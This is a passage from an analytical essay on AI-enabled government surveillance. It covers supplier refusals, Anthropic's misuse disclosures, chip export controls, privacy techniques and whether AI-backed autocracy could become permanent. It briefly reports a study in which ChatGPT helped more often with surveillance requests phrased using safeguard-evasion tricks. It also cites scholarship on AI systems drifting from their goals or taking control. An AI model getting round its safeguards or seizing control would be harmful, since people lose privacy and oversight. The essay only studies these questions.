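Gorski and Toomey (2026) conclude in *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* that legislators should settle the matter. Legislation would answer the objection about unelected power. It would also clarify what is "lawful", which the executive branch often decides in secret, as it did when it began wiretapping Americans without warrants after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

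### How far a supplier's refusal can be relied on

A company's refusal works best when the government has no good alternative. Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, ended in 2019 after employees protested, but the programme continued without Google. Sorting messages by political opinion doesn't require the best model, so a government can also use an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download and run, as the "Peer Review" contractors did.

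Anthropic can't see or switch off a model running on a classified network. This helped the company in court, but it also weakens its rules, because Anthropic can't tell whether an analyst is using the model to read Americans' messages. It has to rely on the contract, on what it trained the model to refuse, and on someone reporting a breach. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly argues that companies are badly placed to police what governments do, because government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data.

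Companies can see more when customers use their ordinary services. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran had used Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, a single consultant for the national security authorities used it to build a system that collects mobile phone data. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* reports that the system covered 25 million SIM cards, about as many as Mali has inhabitants, and had no systematic oversight by judges.

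This case shows the value and limits of usage rules. Anthropic noticed the work and made it public, which a software engineer in Bamako might not have dared to do. But by then Claude had helped one person build what would once have taken a team, any member of which could have refused or talked to a journalist. Banning an account also doesn't delete the code its owner has copied.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested how often ChatGPT refuses to help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent it 110 requests in seven categories, including planning surveillance equipment, profiling individuals and writing code, and read every reply themselves. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language and 40 of the 55 that used known tricks for getting round safeguards. Some replies began with a refusal but then gave the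 help anyway, and few suggested a way to protect people's privacy.

The 60% and 73% figures apply only to those requests. The researchers had adjusted the wording after pilot tests and did not try to build a representative sample. Some of the requests could also have come from people with ordinary jobs, such as an engineer setting up warehouse cameras, and a chatbot that refused them all would be no help to her. The study is therefore better evidence that harmful requests are hard to tell apart from legitimate ones than that ChatGPT's safeguards fail 60% of the time. It also tested only one chatbot.

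Suppliers can change their rules too. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy and the software that detects violations, based on how people use its models. That lets it respond to new abuses, but it could also relax the policy after a change of management or a bad financial year. A supplier's refusal can delay a government and alert the public, as Anthropic's did, but it can't replace a law because the supplier can easily withdraw it and the government can easily work around it.

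### Companies that monitor their critics

Companies may also watch people who oppose them. In an article published in The American Prospect on 9 September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw alleged that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He described part of it as a "pre-crime" approach that would try to predict incidents and sometimes report people to the police before any crime occurred.

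Boguslaw relied mainly on a podcast interview, job advertisements and earlier press reports. In the podcast, an Anthropic security manager recalled that Samdesk, a company that detects risks from public information, had given his team about an hour's warning that a protest had been moved forward. The team took an executive into his hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said the goal was to become "proactive and predictive and preventative". A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time" through a list of persons of interest.

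In the most specific case, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but, citing its internal policy, refused to show them the messages. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and Clubic reports that the police did not arrest him.

Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's questions before publication. It later rejected the headline and the framing, according to TecnoAndroid. It said it was not building a predictive system to monitor activists and had never said it was. It described the team as an ordinary physical security team, the kind any large company has. It did not dispute the advertisement's wording but said activism was only one of many risks the team follows.

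The published evidence supports a narrower claim than the article's. It shows that Anthropic tracks protests near its executives and keeps records on people it considers threatening. It doesn't show that the company keeps files on peaceful critics or scores people by their opinions. "Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's word, but Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) presented the allegation as fact in its headline. A threat to shoot someone is a much better reason to call the police than attendance at a protest.

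Even so, the practice could harm critics who threaten nobody. A company can't detain anyone, but its reports can send police to a person's home, and if it withholds the messages, neither the police nor the accused can check its claims. An AI company also reads, or can have software read, what millions of users tell its chatbot in private. Boguslaw predicts that if the government classed AI companies as critical infrastructure, they would gain more access to federal intelligence and more influence over whom agencies regard as a threat. The government could then use private monitoring to coerce people without a warrant.

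### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China mainly to slow its military progress and its development of the most capable AI. The US has also used export controls directly against surveillance. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese companies, citing repression in Xinjiang. Hikvision nevertheless remained one of the world's largest camera makers.

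The controls apply to the physical chip, which leaves a large gap. A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in Thailand or Singapore. According to MINT Research, a White House adviser said in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used Nvidia's advanced GB300 systems in Thailand, probably to train its models. In January the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control such remote access, but it stalled in the Senate. By late August the Commerce Department was drafting a narrower rule that would attach conditions to the chip's export licence and might require data centres to identify their customers. It had withdrawn an earlier draft on global chip exports in March.

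Evidence that the controls reduce surveillance is thin. The best example is Geedge, whose shortage of chips seems to have slowed its plans to predict people's behaviour. Reading messages takes far less computing power. In the earlier example, 100 million people sent 2 billion messages a day, or 300 billion tokens including instructions. If one chip running a small model processes 10,000 tokens a second, then the government needs:

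300 billion / (10,000 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 350 chips

For a population of 1.4 billion, that comes to about 4,900 chips. Controls that leave a country with tens of thousands of older, rented or domestically made chips can't prevent this. They may still limit larger models that analyse video or combine years of records on each person. They also reduce Nvidia's sales and add paperwork for data centres, and they don't limit surveillance by governments that can buy the chips freely.

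### Proposals for government use of AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes rules for the American government. Congress would set conditions for buying and using AI for military, intelligence, surveillance and policing purposes. It would also close the data-broker loophole, so that agencies could no longer buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Forethought suggests attaching these rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year, because few other bills become law.

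Other proposals would make abuses easier to discover. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee, and national security whistleblowers could speak more freely to Congress. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they write down their reasoning and leave records automatically. The log of FBI searches supports this, since it exposed the searches for protesters. But a log helps only if someone outside the agency can read it, and an AI system's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

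Forethought also supports "law-following AI", which would obey the law even when an official orders otherwise. This could provide some of the resistance that is lost when AI replaces human officials. The proposal doesn't settle which laws count or how a system should judge doubtful cases. It also wouldn't prevent abuses that the law allows. As long as agencies may buy location records, a law-following system would help them find protesters in those records, so the data-broker rule would have to come first.

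Forethought is most optimistic about work that needs no legislation, such as tracking government contracts, filing public records requests and organising AI researchers to refuse certain projects. It doubts that this would make much difference, however, especially for classified projects. It also concedes that some rules would slow governments' adoption of AI, and favours those that reduce capability only slightly.

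Barez and colleagues look for technical protection instead. Their first proposal is to develop privacy methods that work for very large AI systems, above all differential privacy, which limits how much any result can reveal about one person. A method M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

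The smaller ε is, the less the result depends on any individual. A survey with coins shows how this works. Each person privately flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Asked whether they oppose the government, opponents say yes 75% of the time and supporters 25% of the time. The ratio between these, 3, equals e^ε, so ε is about 1.1. If 30% of people are opponents, 40% will say yes, and the pollster can recover the true share:

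(0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30

But only 56% of the people who said yes are opponents, and anyone who said yes can attribute the answer to the coin toss. A government could measure public opinion this way without getting a useful list of opponents. A government that wants such a list has no reason to use the method, so it protects people only if a law requires it or if companies apply it before the data reaches the government. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes AI models less accurate and can't stop a state from installing cameras.

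Their second proposal is software that can explain its decisions well enough for a court to check, for example, whether someone's religion had raised their risk score. They warn that an agency might disclose only the flattering part of an explanation. The third is tools that people can use themselves, for example to alter their faces in photographs so that recognition software fails. These are the most useful of the three in a dictatorship because people need nobody's permission to use them. However, the police can update their software or ban the tools, and in a place like Xinjiang, where the authorities treated hiding as suspicious, using one could be enough to put a person on the list.

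## Whether this control could become permanent

Where laws, courts and companies fail to restrain a dictatorship, people have usually had to wait for it to end. AI monitoring could help a dictatorship last longer, and some writers fear that monitoring combined with other technologies could make it permanent.

### How autocracies have ended

A dictatorship can continue after its dictator loses power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as the written or unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences them. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak replaced him from the same ruling group. More than half of the regimes that did end gave way to another autocracy,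 as the Shah's did in Iran. Monitoring could therefore outlast the ruler who introduced it, because his successor would inherit the cameras and databases.

According to figures from Frantz and colleagues, coups and protests together account for about half of the falls of autocracies between 1946 and 2000 but only about a third of those between 2001 and 2017, because the share caused by coups dropped sharply. Other causes include lost elections, wars and reforms from above. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, links the decline in coups to the end of the Cold War, which changed what Western powers wanted abroad and left far fewer military regimes. These changes had little to do with surveillance, and the shares could change again.

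Monitoring would affect some endings much more than others:

| Ending | Would monitoring prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Popular revolt | Often, if police can stop it early, but much less once huge crowds are out |
| Coup | It makes plotting more dangerous, but the people who run the system could plot too |
| Split among leaders | Uncertain, because reports of discontent can also turn colleagues against the ruler |
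| Succession | It can't keep a ruler alive, though it may help his chosen heir find rivals |
| War | Hardly, because it doesn't stop a stronger army |
| Economic failure | No, though it may suppress the protests that follow |
| Negotiated reform | Not if the rulers want reform, but it may remove the fear that makes them negotiate |

Economic failure matters more than its place in the table suggests. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. Low income and slow or negative growth predicted breakdown, and low income was strongly linked to popular uprisings. Better information about dissidents doesn't make a country richer, and may make it poorer if Lichter and colleagues are right that dense networks of Stasi informers lowered incomes.

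In Djuve and colleagues' data, regimes most often ended through coups or through changes guided by the people in power. The second group includes dictatorships that opened up, but also elected presidents who seized extra powers, so it doesn't show how often dictators reform. Surveillance can't stop rulers from choosing to reform, but they often do so because they expect something worse otherwise, and a government confident of detecting every revolt early has less reason to compromise.

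### How small yearly risks add up

If a regime has the same risk r of ending every year, its chance of lasting n years is:

(1 − r)^n

| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 50 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 15% | 0.05% | almost zero |
| 2% | 36% | 2% | almost zero |
| 0.2% | 90% | 67% | 14% |
| 0.02% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

The top row uses 2%, the usual yearly risk of falling that Frantz and colleagues found for dictatorships. At that risk, a regime would probably fall within 50 years. If the risk were cut to 0.2%, it would probably survive for 200 years, which would be permanent for the people living under it. It would still probably fall within 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

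No data show that AI monitoring can reduce a dictatorship's risk of falling to 0.2% a year. Suppose 20 dictatorships had each used advanced monitoring for ten years and none had fallen. Even if their true risk were 1.5% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no falls in those 200 regime-years. Ruling out a risk of 0.2% or more by the same standard would take about 1,500 regime-years without a fall. The calculation also assumes that regimes fall independently, but the revolts of 1989 and 2011 spread across borders.

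Even estimates of past risk depend on what counts as the end of a regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Pahlavi shahs as one regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes and Geddes and colleagues count 487, including democracies. The risk also varies from year to year, since it may jump when a ruler dies or loses a war.

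### Caplan and Ord on lasting totalitarianism

The American economist Bryan Caplan made an early case for worrying about this in a book chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat". A totalitarian government tries to control almost every part of life. Caplan published extracts on Econlib (2005), and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by a careers-advice organisation, summarises the rest. The brackets show which of his premises concern monitoring:

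1. Past totalitarian regimes either lost a war or became milder under new leaders, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China after Mao. (Other)
2. New leaders relaxed control partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. (Other)
3. Technology could keep future regimes strict, through better surveillance (monitoring), and through control of behaviour or longer lives for leaders (other).
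4. A world government would leave no freer country for comparison. (Other)

He concludes that totalitarian rule could last far longer than it has so far. His argument depends on what he calls the totalitarian dilemma. A regime that wants to last has to choose committed successors, but to keep up with rival states it has to expose those successors to foreign ideas that weaken their commitment. Monitoring could help by showing which candidates have lost faith. 80,000 Hours adds that better lie detection could do the same.

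Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. 80,000 Hours thought this much too high, but it had restated the estimate as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which goes further than Caplan's claim. A later version of the 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are informed guesses, not based on a measured rate.

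In *The Precipice* (2020), which 80,000 Hours quotes at length, the philosopher Toby Ord argues more cautiously that an enforced dystopia is a realistic possibility. He says that Hitler and Stalin each built an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its people, and that AI could automatically monitor everything that happens in public places and online. He also says that the internet and encrypted messages help rebels, so his conclusion depends on the premise that the balance may shift towards control. He considers the chance of this "credible".

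Ord counts such a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential for a good future, for example by lasting until something else wipes people out. It doesn't have to be inescapable or last millions of years. If people could recover afterwards, he would call it a dark age. By this standard, even several centuries of successful repression might not count as lock-in.

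### Institutions run by machines

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case that an institution could last for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument runs:

1. Computers could preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals, or even whole artificial minds that understand them, without loss. (Other)
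2. AI systems could go on pursuing those goals faithfully. (Other)
3. These systems could do all the work the institution needs, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. (Other)
4. They could watch any people or machines that might threaten it. (Monitoring)
5. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, no outside force on Earth could overthrow it. (Other)

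Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could survive for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

The first premise rests on digital error correction. If each copy of a fact independently has a 10% chance of damage, the majority of three copies will be wrong at most 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Adding more copies can make the risk arbitrarily small. A meteor could destroy all the copies in one place, so the institution would also have to spread them around the world.

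The second premise is less certain, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, because an AI system that learns new facts may also change its goals. To guard against this, they suggest restarting systems often from a tested version, having several systems vote on hard decisions, and using other AI systems to inspect their reasoning. These inspections resemble the surveillance of officials, except that an inspector can copy an AI system and test it thousands of times. But nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a goal. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building stronger AI without solving this problem, AI systems will probably take control themselves.

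This argument relies less on monitoring than one might expect. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI system as capable as a human to watch each person constantly. They estimate that enough computing power for one such system cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 a year. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. They expect the price to fall steeply. They also expect much less surveillance to be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

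A regime whose essential work was all done by loyal machines could probably even let people criticise it. Censorship protects today's dictators because criticism might persuade soldiers, officials or crowds to turn against them. Critics of a machine-run regime would have nobody to persuade who could threaten it. So the argument for the longest-lasting control depends much more on the regime no longer needing people's cooperation than on its ability to read their opinions.

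Finnveden and colleagues also think lock-in could arrive gradually. A government might first invest in surviving a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries. If societies have a fixed chance each year of entering a very stable order, they will eventually enter one. The yearly risks in the table therefore count both against and for permanent control, because unstable regimes keep falling until a stable one replaces them. This holds only if such an order is possible and its chance of arising doesn't shrink towards zero.

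### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the state, perhaps irreversibly, even if nobody plans a dictatorship or stages an AI-enabled coup. The argument rests mainly on AI replacing people, rather than on monitoring. States have looked after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could increasingly do that work, and states and companies that refuse to replace people may lose out to those that do. AI monitoring could also make it easier to control people who object.

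Amodei shares this worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that people lose political power when the state no longer needs their work. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But pensioners vote, and Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its courts, army and civil service. These examples show that institutions can protect people whose work the state doesn't need as long as other people keep those institutions running, but not what would happen if machines ran them.

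Amodei's 2026 essay on this subject is mostly about deliberate repression. Like Davidson and colleagues, he argues that AI could free rulers from depending on people to carry out their orders. Of the four tools he fears most, only one is AI monitoring, which would read all electronic communications and find disloyalty before it grows. The others are swarms of autonomous drones, personalised propaganda that works on people for years, and AI advice on strategy. He adds that each generation of AI can help build the next, which may let the leading country keep increasing its lead. He concludes that repression could become extremely hard to reform or overthrow, and might even extend worldwide.

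Amodei thinks it may be possible to list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never shown it in words or actions. Nothing in the evidence on flagging individuals supports this. A government also couldn't check whether it had listed those people correctly, because they would have done nothing to confirm their disagreement. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, however, because drones that always carry out orders would protect a ruler even if the list were full of mistakes.

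Amodei's remedies include denying China advanced chips and giving AI to the armies and intelligence services of democracies. Anthropic has supplied such agencies, so it has a commercial interest in the second remedy. He also names AI companies among the possible threats, and wants an absolute ban on mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own people.

### When safety might require surveillance

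The philosopher Nick Bostrom has the opposite worry, that a free society may watch its people too little to survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs might have been one if anybody could have made them from common materials. Bostrom argues that such a technology would probably devastate civilisation unless the world had far stronger global governance and policing that could stop attacks in advance.

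The policing might have to cover everyone. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, there are 8,000 such people in the world, and a system that stops 99% of them still misses 80. The harm from missing one would be so great that almost any number of false alarms would seem worthwhile. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for signs of danger and alerts human officers. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it.

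Caplan had already warned that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could make totalitarianism more likely, which he considers the greater threat. The Cato Institute makes the related argument that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go. Both arguments imply that, even if a black ball could exist, the protection might be as bad as the danger, and that which is worse depends on how likely each one is. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how to weigh the two and suggests looking for forms of surveillance that allow more privacy and public oversight.

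Another reply is that governments can watch dangerous materials instead of people. Amodei proposes defending against engineered diseases with safeguards in AI models, early detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines, none of which requires reading everyone's messages. But he expects these defences to have limits, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccinating people takes time and organisation. *Democratising Risk* calls on researchers who study existential risk to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make judgements about such risks more democratic. That would make it harder for a few experts or officials to justify permanent surveillance by citing a danger nobody else can assess, though it wouldn't make a dangerous technology any safer.

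Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilisation would need surveillance to guard against weapons that could destroy it, whether or not it wanted lock-in. Once it had that surveillance, it might need little extra effort to make its government much more stable.

### Objections to permanence

**Rivalry between states** could keep this control from becoming permanent, but only while at least one rival is willing and able to interfere. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after 12 years. Rivals can also force change without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Amodei fears a world of several AI-armed blocs like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each repressing its own people and none strong enough to conquer the others. North Korea's rulers have already survived for decades next to a much richer and freer country.

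Caplan argues on Econlib that revolutions bring fanatics to power, while the stable regimes that follow attract cautious opportunists, so later dictators are usually milder. If so, extreme repression would end sooner, though dictatorship would not necessarily end with it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, apparently because most lose power before old age can remove them. But that average is weak evidence about rulers as secure as Stalin and Mao, who both died in office and whose deaths changed their countries. If AI systems that don't age held power themselves, the objection about succession would no longer apply.

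A country that punishes criticism may keep bad policies and discourage inventors, and the findings of Djuve and colleagues suggest that the resulting slow growth would put the regime at risk. A regime that has competitors or needs its population would therefore probably not last as long. A world government would have no competitors to fall behind, so its control could still be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such a government might deliberately halt technological progress, because new inventions and ideas could change its goals.

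A regime's opponents can also use AI, to find leaks, translate banned texts or spot a fake persona in their group chat. Amodei argues that defending against the most powerful AI will require AI of comparable power, which people under a dictatorship won't have. He may be right about drones, but a dissident can encrypt a message without matching the state's computing power. Such tools may make repression more expensive and less reliable, which is a reason to expect the regime to end sooner but doesn't show that it must fall.

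**Unseen errors.** A ruler who punishes honest reports may not notice a famine or a failing army until it is too late, and the calibration dilemma adds more mistakes. If such errors kept accumulating, they would eventually threaten any regime, so in principle its control could not be permanent. But we can't predict from this when that control would end. A regime can survive many disasters if nobody is able to take advantage of them, as Mao's did after a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

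Machines could report bad news that officials might be afraid to report, which would remove one source of error, but a world run by one system would have fewer independent people to notice its other mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues say they are unsure how much surveillance a dominant institution would need, mainly because of cybersecurity. A single hack might cause worldwide damage if power is highly centralised, whereas many separate governments would contain the damage.
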